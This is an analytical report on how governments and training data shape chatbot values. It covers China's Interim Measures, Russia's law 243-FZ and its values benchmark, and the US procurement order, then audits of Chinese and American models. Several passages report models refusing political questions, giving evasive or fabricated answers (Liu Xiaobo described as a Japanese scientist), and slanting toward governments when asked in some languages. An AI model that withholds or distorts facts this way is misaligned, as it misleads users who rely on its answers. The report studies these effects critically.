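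This is a good argument for local knowledge, since people in Amman know more than people in Amsterdam about what a nurse costs in Amman. It is a much weaker argument for local values, because the result depends on each group having better evidence about a quantity that has a true value. The model also can't show whether AI reduces disagreement, because everyone in it ends up agreeing even without AI.

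Its results also give reason for caution about national systems. Suppose a country's majority is twice as large as its minority, and both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority gets more than 80 per cent of the weight in training, the AI leaves people worse informed than they would be without it, and the error grows as the groups mix less. For a minority, a national model can have the same faults as a global one. Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably fix this. When reliance on the AI is low, extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separate but does harm if they mix freely or hardly mix at all.

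### Would the loop work like this in practice?

Language models can double count evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models sets of reports, some of which only repeated earlier ones, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The prompts stated which reports were repeats, but after ordinary training on the correct probabilities, eight repeats of the same evidence still shifted the models' answers by about as much as a move from 50 to 73 per cent.

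Extra training on where reports came from reduced this shift by about 90 per cent, and the models still responded to new evidence. So developers could correct for double counting if they knew the history of each piece of evidence. They seldom know it, because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user got her opinion from an earlier version of the model.

Qiu and colleagues expect fact-checking, among other forces, to work against lock-in. In their model, users keep making their own observations, but the echo outweighs them. Real people who catch a chatbot in an obvious error may trust it less. If users' trust fell from 0.12 to 0.08 while the chatbot's stayed at 0.12, the product would drop from 1.44 to 0.96. Under the model's equations, the echo would then lose half its weight every 17 circuits, and beliefs would drift back to the truth. Lock-in therefore lasts only while trust stays high.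 Fact-checking works best on matters such as the price of home care, and it can't settle questions of value such as how much of her career a daughter owes her father.

Rival models may help less than one would expect. Suppose all 100 users consult two chatbots and split their trust equally, 0.06 for each, while both chatbots learn from every user with trust of 0.12. The same evidence now returns to users by two weaker routes, but the total is still 100 × (0.12 × 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.06) = 1.44. A rival makes a difference if it learns from different people or evidence, but many don't, because developers train their models on much the same public text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

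Qiu and colleagues' version for chatbots also leaves out conversations between users. Including them would make lock-in easier, since each link between users gives old evidence another way to return. But people also give one another ideas that didn't come from a chatbot. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. These findings are mildly reassuring, but they compare mixed groups with AI-only groups, so they can't show what adding AI does to a human society.

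How much developers retrain on their users is harder to establish. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and most let users opt out. So chats can feed back into the models, but the policies don't reveal how much of a model's training comes from them or how strongly they affect its values. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on ratings usually changed a model's stances only slightly, which suggests that λ₁ could be small for values. Models also gain some abilities, such as solving mathematical problems, from training that doesn't depend on users' opinions.

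Developers could try to break the loop by keeping text from before chatbots existed, filtering out AI-written text or paying people to write new material. But as *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out, clean data can't restore the independence of people whose behaviour AI has already shaped. A Jordanian hired to write new examples, for example, may have consulted a chatbot about family matters for years.

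The assumption that there is a true quantity to estimate is the hardest one to carry over to values. Two people who disagree about a daughter's duty may have seen the same evidence, and more observations of ill parents won't necessarily make them agree. Qiu and colleagues extend their argument to questions without objective answers by referring to harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery, instead of false ones. Their theorem doesn't cover this extension, because it measures error as distance from a true value. Narrowing also isn't always harmful. For example, few people regret that opinion on slavery became less diverse.

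The model applies better to people's beliefs about one another's values. The share of a woman's neighbours who think she should stay is a real quantity, but she has only a small, noisy sample from which to estimate it. If a national chatbot tells her that people here expect daughters to stay, she may treat this as independent evidence, although the chatbot learned it partly from people who had heard the same thing from an earlier version. In this way, a whole country could become sure that far more of its people agree than actually do.

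Unlike the hours of care, this quantity can change in response to what people believe about it. If enough women stay because they think everyone expects it, and tell their daughters to do the same, the expectation becomes real. The results of a later survey would then match the chatbot's description of the country.

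## What do governments require in the name of national values, and does it show in the answers?

The feedback loop between a chatbot and its users can arise without planning, but a government can try to decide what goes into it. At an AI conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that a model trained on foreign values "subtly prompts these very values to millions of users", according to *IN BRIEF*, a summary of his speech by the state news agency TASS. Experiments give this worry some support, since slanted chatbots can change people's opinions and moral judgments, sometimes for weeks. Putin wants to develop Russian models in response, and a new law provides for the state to check their values.

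A state-aligned system is an AI system that is required, or trained by its developers, to give answers that fit a government's positions. It doesn't necessarily reflect the culture of the people it serves. For example, a chatbot could repeat the government's position on every protest and border dispute, but give a woman with a sick father the same career advice as ChatGPT.

### China's rules for public chatbots

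China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They extend the government's existing method of censoring social media to chatbots. Companies do the censoring, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises them and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu describe the main provisions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

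Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism and harmony, but also freedom and democracy. A developer could learn little from the list alone about what a chatbot may say. The article's prohibitions are more informative, covering content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability.

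Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC before releasing these services to the public. 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Developers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content, and retrain models that produce it. The rules therefore affect pretraining, post-training and filters, which are most of the places where values can enter a system. Under Article 21, violators face penalties from existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data protection.

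Regulators also test the answers. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reported that special CAC teams audited models mainly for a high rate of "appropriate" responses to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against what it called the abuse of AI technology. The CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. Other companies, including 360, improved their software for recognising and blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

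### Russia's test of "spiritual and moral values"

Putin signed Russia's law on AI, No. 243-FZ, on 26 July 2026, and it has been in force since 1 September. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026) recount in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* that a first draft in March covered everything from individuals' rights to intellectual property. Lawyers, businesses and even bodies close to the government criticised it heavily. The law that parliament passed in July is mostly about state support for large foundation models, which it defines as general models with at least one billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software. This threshold is low enough that even India's small Param 1 would meet it.

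Developers can apply for one of two statuses. A "sovereign" model must be developed and fully controlled at every stage by a Russian company and run in Russian data centres. A "national" model must also have a Russian developer, but it can use openly licensed foreign components, according to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей*. Both kinds must conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

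Applying is voluntary, but BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reports that a positive assessment gives a developer access to state support, including public procurement. Developers with a status will also be able to train on government data, except personal data and secrets. In sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, the government will decide when only sovereign or national models are allowed, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин определит случаи для использования только суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026). A company could decline all this and still offer a chatbot, but Russia's leading developers, Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS, depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill, so their choice isn't entirely free.

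The values come from Presidential Decree 809. Its list, as quoted in CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность*, includes life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, creative work, the priority of the spiritual over the material, mercy, justice, collectivism, historical memory and the unity of Russia's peoples.

Many people outside Russia would accept most of this list, and it doesn't settle hard cases. Suppose the woman with the job offer abroad asks a Russian chatbot whether to leave her sick father. The list includes reasons to stay, such as a strong family, mercy and the continuity of generations, and reasons to go, such as creative work, dignity and her rights and freedoms. The relative weight of these values would distinguish a Russian answer, but the decree doesn't rank them, so whoever writes the test's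 reference answers will have to.

The plan is to turn the list into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions with reference answers. Aleksei Borshchov, who designs AI projects at a Russian software company, told the press that many of the categories don't translate directly into technical tasks. He thought developers and officials could agree only on procedure, such as a common set of provocative questions and a record of which version of the model the laboratory tested. The lawyer Dmitry Galantsev warned that vague criteria could lead to selective enforcement.

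Officials and companies also disagreed about whether to publish the questions. At a government working group on 13 August, the FSB security service wanted to keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Нейросети на скрепах*. Companies replied that a secret test would be unreasonably hard to pass and would slow development. One proposed compromise was a public test for practice and a secret final exam on the same topics with different wording. Kommersant also reported that Yandex had presented the concept for the benchmark. Yandex denied this in Moskva News Agency's *«Яндекс» не представлял концепцию проверки ИИ на духовные ценности*, saying it had only taken part in the discussion and argued for open content.

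A model can learn to pass a published test without changing how it answers anything else. But if developers don't know which topics the test covers or what score they need, the test becomes, as Borshchov put it, a lottery. Keeping the test secret would also stop citizens from seeing which answers to moral questions the state considers correct.

On 27 November the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft decree under which the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test AI models. Developers would test their own models first, disclose the architecture and training process, and give the institute unlimited access. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that the institute would compare the models' answers with reference data, partly using other AI systems as graders,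 and that it would update and publish the test tasks no more than once a year. That is closer to the companies' position than to the FSB's.

Security agencies would then have to approve the application, and a government commission would make the final decision, according to Vedomosti's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026). The August plan would have let developers choose from several approved laboratories and left the decision to the ministry. The November version gives the testing to one state institute.

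The decree was still a draft at the end of November 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 March 2027. No Russian model can have passed the check yet, so any official slant in today's Russian chatbots must have another source. Companies already filter forbidden requests to comply with Russia's other content laws.

### Russian models with Chinese foundations

Many of the models that developers might submit for these statuses are partly Chinese. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. T-Bank and MTS also built their models on successive versions of Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers modelled the architecture on that of China's DeepSeek.

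A developer who borrows only an architecture, the plan for how a model's parts fit together, does not inherit any views, but one who starts from Qwen's weights also starts with whatever stances and refusals Qwen learned. Further training may remove some of them, but the developer has to know what to look for. Putin worries about foreign values, and ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot*, a Czech public television report, points out that Chinese models have to respect Chinese values, which may differ from Russian ones as much as Western values do.

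The proposed check could pass a "national" model that still has Chinese political censorship. A test based on Decree 809 could establish that the model gives favorable answers about patriotism and strong families, but it might not include questions about a Chinese dissident or the status of Taiwan. A "sovereign" model should avoid this problem, but its developer would need far more resources. The draft requires each computing cluster used for a sovereign model to perform at least four billion billion operations per second, four times the requirement for a national one, and export controls bar Russia from buying advanced Western chips.

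### American conditions on what the government buys

The United States sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy, though it has no official list of values for chatbots. President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, setting out two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give priority to factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", according to White House guidance quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

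That guidance, from December 2025, told agencies to write the principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. Edwards (2026), in *White House AI Action Plan*, notes that agencies should avoid forcing suppliers to reveal a model's weights. But agencies may have to ask a company that resells somebody else's model about its hidden instructions, further training and filters.

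The order was still in effect in late 2026, when the Pentagon was only then turning it into contract terms. Harper (2026) reported on 23 October, in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, that the department's head of contracting policy had sent its buyers guidance. Suppliers will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an AI answer that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

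| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public services that can influence opinion | Models whose developers want "sovereign" or "national" status | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Standard | Core socialist values and a list of prohibited content | Russian law and traditional spiritual and moral values | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| Who judges | The CAC | A state institute, security agencies and a government commission (draft) | The agency that buys the model |
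| Cost of failing | Fines or closure | No status, so less state support | Loss of the contract |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since August 2023 | Law in force, test not yet adopted | In force, with Pentagon contract terms since October 2026 |

Like the other two, the American order appears to favor particular values, since the word "woke" in its title shows which lean the government has in mind. Leibo and colleagues would doubt that any official can define neutrality without relying on the assumptions of a particular culture. Companies may also prefer to train one model for all their customers, so the government's terms could affect the version the public uses.

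But the legal differences matter more. The American government is acting as a customer, as Abu Dhabi reportedly was when it asked for a version of ChatGPT suited to its needs. The American order applies only to chatbots the government buys, so a company can refuse the terms, lose that customer and go on selling a chatbot the government dislikes. In China, a provider that fails the assessment can't legally offer its chatbot to the public. Russia's system falls in between, because it works mainly through rewards, but the largest developers depend on the state that provides them.

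### Refusals and false answers in Chinese models

Of the three sets of rules, only China's have been in force long enough for researchers to look for their effects. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (three from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and the subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site. The researchers asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

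When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even with refusals excluded.

When a model refuses to answer, the user can at least tell that something is missing. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which left out every key part of the correct answer. These made up about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the OpenAI models. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had a rate of only about 8 per cent, perhaps because a model that doesn't answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Counting only refusals would therefore make BaiChuan look much more censored than DeepSeek, when part of the difference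 is in how they are censored.

The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others avoided the subject. One answer to a question about internet censorship described managing the internet lawfully to create a clean online space, but did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. The rest were fabricated. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

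Censorship can also affect people who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Is regulation the cause?

Chinese models could differ from American ones for reasons unrelated to the Interim Measures. After decades of censorship, Chinese text contains little about some protests and dissidents, so a model trained on it may lack the information. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole explanation, the refusals should have largely disappeared. All the models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

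The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 of the 145 questions that dealt with less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss. If the gap arose because Chinese companies had less money and expertise, or different customers, their models should do worse on these questions too. The overall refusal rates therefore understate how often Chinese models refuse sensitive questions. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of all the questions. If it had answered all 30 of the milder ones, it would have refused about 45 per cent of the rest (0.36 × 145 / 115).

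Neither test completely rules out missing information as an explanation. What a model learns in Chinese partly carries over to its answers in English, so gaps in Chinese text can affect those answers too. Pan and Xu chose the milder questions partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them, so Chinese training text should be adequate on those topics. Their method also counted short replies containing phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, which could include some cases where the model lacked the information.

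ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain the difference, and one early model is not enough to establish a trend.

Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and doesn't prove that the rules caused the refusals. But the regulator, the CAC, publicly reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content after its campaign, which makes it hard to believe that regulation played no part. It is still uncertain how much of the gap comes from such measures and how much from the text the models were trained on.

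The models in this study date from 2023 and early 2025, so its percentages may not describe current products. Pan and Xu also tested the models through a programming interface rather than the apps most people use, which can have additional controls. Ernie Bot's app, for example, sometimes suggested a change of topic and then erased the conversation.

Their questions also didn't cover how to treat a parent or choose a career. In the 2026 audit that placed language models on the World Values Survey's map, four Chinese models were among the ten that fell in the self-expressive half. Chinese regulation evidently hasn't given those models a distinctively Chinese outlook on life, even though the Interim Measures describe their standard in terms of values. The evidence for state influence is strongest in answers about the Party, its leaders and its critics.

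### State media in everyone's training text

A government can influence models it has no power to regulate, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models* (2026). The first five are about China, and the last compares 37 other countries.

**Study 1** looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a large public collection of training text. Waight and colleagues had 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to scripts from the government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX by counting shared runs of five words:

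similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are lists of how often each five-word run occurs in the two documents. If each document has 100 different runs and they share 20, the similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the topic. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material from other pages that had copied it.

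**Study 2** tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text, which can't be checked directly because their makers don't publish their training data. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave the models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. Completing a phrase is good evidence that a model saw it in training, but it doesn't show that the phrase affects the model's opinions.

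**Study 3** tested that effect directly. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, a small open model, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China. They measured how often its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no overall change.

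After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer to almost 80 per cent of the questions in Chinese. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on ordinary web pages still described China as an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news denied this and described China as a democratic country. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

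This is the only one of the six studies to change the training text and measure the effect, so it is the best evidence that state media can cause a slant. But the original Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese, and 6,400 articles probably make more difference to such a model than to one trained on hundreds of millions of Chinese pages. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

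**Study 4** returned to commercial models. If these models absorb state media mainly through Chinese text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. They read both in a single language, after translation, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt to be more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent on questions that weren't about China.

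An AI judge then compared answers from more models. On questions about China, it preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt in 72.6 per cent of cases for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent for the more capable GPT-4o. The figure also rose among Anthropic's models, from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. For several models, asking in Chinese also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, so asking in Chinese did not make the models more favourable to every government.

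**Study 5** replaced the researchers' questions with ones that real people had asked. It used 822 messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The answers again favoured the Chinese government more when the question was in Chinese.

Study 6 tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their national language's speakers, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. For each country, they asked models about 134 questions in the national language and in English. In countries with low press freedom, the models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were somewhat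 more critical. The result held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison.

This last study is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway in wealth, in how much text they put online and perhaps in how politely people write about leaders. Any of these might make a model's answers more favourable. The Chinese studies make state media the most plausible explanation, but they can't establish it for Turkmenistan or Vietnam. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, and base their conclusion on how well the six studies fit together.

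### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and Waight and colleagues have since repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 with newer ones. The newer models completed state media phrases much more often than the older ones, and all their answers were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English overall. Across 38 countries, models' answers tended to become more favourable to a government in its own language where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, so differences in press freedom could account statistically for about four fifths of the variation between countries.

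The team also compared nine current models with one another. An AI judge read pairs of answers in the same language and chose the one more favourable to China. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each model with the formula

P(model i judged more favourable than model j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

which has the same form as the one developers use to learn from people's ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score in both Chinese and English. Its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's name for its own system of government.

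This is more recent evidence that a Chinese model differs from its foreign competitors, but it measures praise, not refusals. It can't show whether DeepSeek now refuses more or fewer questions than in early 2025. A model could become more willing to discuss politics while following the government's position more closely, and users might consider that an improvement.

### Two routes into the answers

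State influence can therefore reach a chatbot through rules its developer has to follow or through state media in its training text. The two often occur together but leave different signs.

Government rules should produce the largest differences between developers, because a company under the CAC's supervision has reason to restrict its model in every language. Refusals limited to sensitive topics also look more like the result of a policy than a habit learned from text. Pan and Xu found this pattern. Users who dislike the restrictions can avoid them by using a foreign model, if the government allows it.

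When training text includes state media, a model's answers should differ most between languages. Waight and colleagues found this in American models whose makers had no obligation to please Beijing. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia who distrusts DeepSeek and uses ChatGPT instead may still get an answer that leans towards the Chinese government, and a fluent answer gives her less reason for suspicion than a refusal would. She also can't see which newspaper a claim came from, a loss of sourcing that Waight and colleagues compare to laundering.

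China's own models are exposed to both influences, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead in English suggests that something besides the language of the question affects its answers, which could be the regulator's demands or a larger share of Chinese text in its training.

Influence can spread further when developers build on someone else's model. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists. A company outside China that adapts a model like Qwen may unknowingly pass on its censorship, and Russian developers could do the same in models they label "national".

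The second route is a problem for countries that want their own AI, even if the government never gives developers orders. An independent team in Turkmenistan might train a model on local text to escape the cultural skew of American models. Much of the political text available to the team would come from state-controlled media, so the model could learn the government's account of the country along with local recipes and proverbs. The more the team relies on local sources, the less text it will have from people who disagree with the government. Russia's offer of government data to approved developers, and Putin's call to digitise more "reliable" material for training, could have a similar effect there.

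Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be greatest where an institution publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language with little other text online and few speakers abroad. Other institutions can meet these conditions too. In a smaller test, the researchers found signs that official vaccination schedules also affect models' answers, an effect that health ministries would presumably welcome.

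They believe that state media's effect on foreign models has so far been unintentional. Governments now have a reason to seek that effect deliberately, and some have an advantage. State outlets have public money and often make their articles free to read, so the programs that collect training text can easily copy them. Many independent newspapers need subscribers and put their articles behind paywalls, and some, including the New York Times, have sued to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

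## Does a state-aligned AI system make citizens think alike?

An audit can show that a chatbot favours a government, but not that its users do. A woman in Chengdu who asks about a job abroad might skim past a line about serving the motherland to read the visa rules. Even if the line persuaded her, citizens as a whole wouldn't necessarily think more alike. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) treats the narrowing of public ideas and the hardening of each person's existing views as separate risks. For example, a state-aligned system that made loyal citizens more loyal but didn't sway critics would harden views without making citizens think alike.

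The worry that a state-aligned AI system will make citizens think alike can come fully true only if they ask it about politics or morality, trust its answers and lack other sources that would correct them. The influence also has to last, and developers have to train later models on what these citizens write, or the effect won't grow from one model to the next. No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have randomly given some citizens a state-aligned chatbot and then followed their political views, so most of the evidence is indirect.

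| What has to happen | Strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens ask about politics or morality | Weak | Surveys count users more often than subjects |
| They trust the answers | Fair for China | Trusting a chatbot isn't the same as adopting its views |
| They lack alternatives | Good for China, mixed for Russia | Many people who could get round censorship don't try |
| The influence lasts | Fair | It comes from news media, not chatbots |
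| Their words train later models | Weak | Developers reveal little about their data |

### Do people ask, and do they trust the answers?

In a September 2025 poll of 1,600 Russian adults, reported by TASS, 51 per cent had used AI in the past year. The most common purpose, at 63 per cent, was finding information, a category that covers everyday questions about train times as well as political ones about the war in Ukraine. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes chatbots as an emerging information gateway for millions of Chinese. It reports that the Party's censorship extended to chatbots during a local protest over official failures, while the social media site Weibo was blocking searches about the protest, which suggests that the censors expected people to ask chatbots about the news.

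The most direct evidence on trust comes from Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*. In early 2025 they surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. On a five-point scale, participants rated DeepSeek's competence and reliability at 3.58 and ChatGPT's at 3.50. The gap was wider for emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18), which includes willingness to tell the chatbot about one's feelings.

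DeepSeek's lead was larger among people who trusted their government more. It led on emotional trust by 0.43 points among people whose trust in government was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.09 points among those with low trust. The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether trust in the government causes trust in DeepSeek or whether patriotism explains both. It also excluded people who have used only Chinese chatbots, who might be the easiest to influence.

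A state-aligned chatbot could widen divisions in a population if only some people trust the government. Suppose half a country trusts its government and the other half doesn't, and average support for some policy is 7 out of 10 in the trusting half and 5 in the other. A chatbot that favours the policy moves everyone in the trusting half halfway from their current score to 10, and the other half ignores it. Views within the trusting half become more alike, and average support across the country rises from 6 to 6.75, but the gap between the halves grows from 2 points to 3.5.

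In this example, people who distrust a chatbot ignore it. That may be too optimistic, since Cheng and colleagues found that lower trust in an AI didn't weaken the effect of its agreement with users.

### What happened when students could read uncensored news

The best evidence on alternatives and lasting influence predates ChatGPT. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. Chen and Yang set aside the 331 who already used software to bypass China's internet censorship and gave a random two thirds of the rest 18 months' free use of such software, which normally cost $25 a month.

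When students received access to the anti-censorship software and nothing else, only 55 per cent activated it. The researchers also gave some students a free account with a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. Students who actively used the anti-censorship software spent their time on Google, YouTube and other blocked sites, and fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

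Some students with access also received four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they got newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. For the next two, Chen and Yang paid them $2.50 for each correct answer to quiz questions whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. Students who had activated the software then read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. Much of the increase outlasted the payments, and by the end about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew their access.

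According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, students newly exposed to uncensored news reported 21.3 per cent lower trust in the government than students without access, and were more pessimistic about the economy. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad, but no more inclined to protest.

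Across all the measures of knowledge, belief and behaviour, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. The change is modest for 18 months, but it came from a few minutes of reading a week. This is good evidence that censorship keeps some people's political views closer to the government's than they would otherwise be. But these are changes in averages, and the participants were students, many of them at an elite university, so the result is a rough guide to the rest of China.

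The effect also spread slowly. A student was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a sensitive event if her roommate followed foreign news and knew about it. Chen and Yang calculate that at this rate, censorship would survive even if many more students had free access. If every student also got the encouragement, enough would read and discuss foreign news to inform the whole student body. Yang told the American Economic Association that researchers have to think about demand for information as well as supply.

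A foreign chatbot could raise or lower demand for uncensored information. A student who uses ChatGPT for homework can also ask it for a summary of a censored protest, which takes less effort than finding a newspaper. But Chen and Yang's students also had easy access to uncensored news, and few of them looked. A domestic chatbot might lower demand further, because a fluent answer can satisfy someone who would otherwise have kept searching.

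### Friction and slogans

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who helped trace state media into AI training text, offers an explanation for the low demand. In Farrell's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, she distinguishes censorship by fear, which threatens punishment, from two less visible methods. Friction makes information harder to reach, such as by slowing a website or moving a search result. Flooding surrounds it with distracting material. Both work because most people online are impatient. Stanford REAP's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* compares friction to a tax on information.

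Friction can fail as a form of censorship when people notice it. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) shows that when China suddenly blocked Instagram, many users who had never evaded censorship learned how to do so to keep using the site. According to Stanford APARC, these users soon moved on from pictures of pop stars to banned political material. In *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts argues that people resist censorship if they are aware of it, have a reason to seek the information and have the means to get it.

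A chatbot can keep users' awareness of censorship low by answering instead of refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright but often left facts out or reworded them, particularly on governance, civic rights and public mobilisation. By Roberts's reasoning, these edited answers should censor more effectively than refusals, because they give users no reason to look elsewhere.

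Loud propaganda can have the opposite effect from quiet censorship. In a 2016 experiment reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Haifeng Huang (2018) randomly assigned 598 Chinese internet users to see one of three pieces of real state propaganda or none. The pieces were a gushing poem about Xi Jinping's visit to state media, an editorial attacking a critic in the language of the Cultural Revolution, and a report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers had liked a much-ridiculed television gala.

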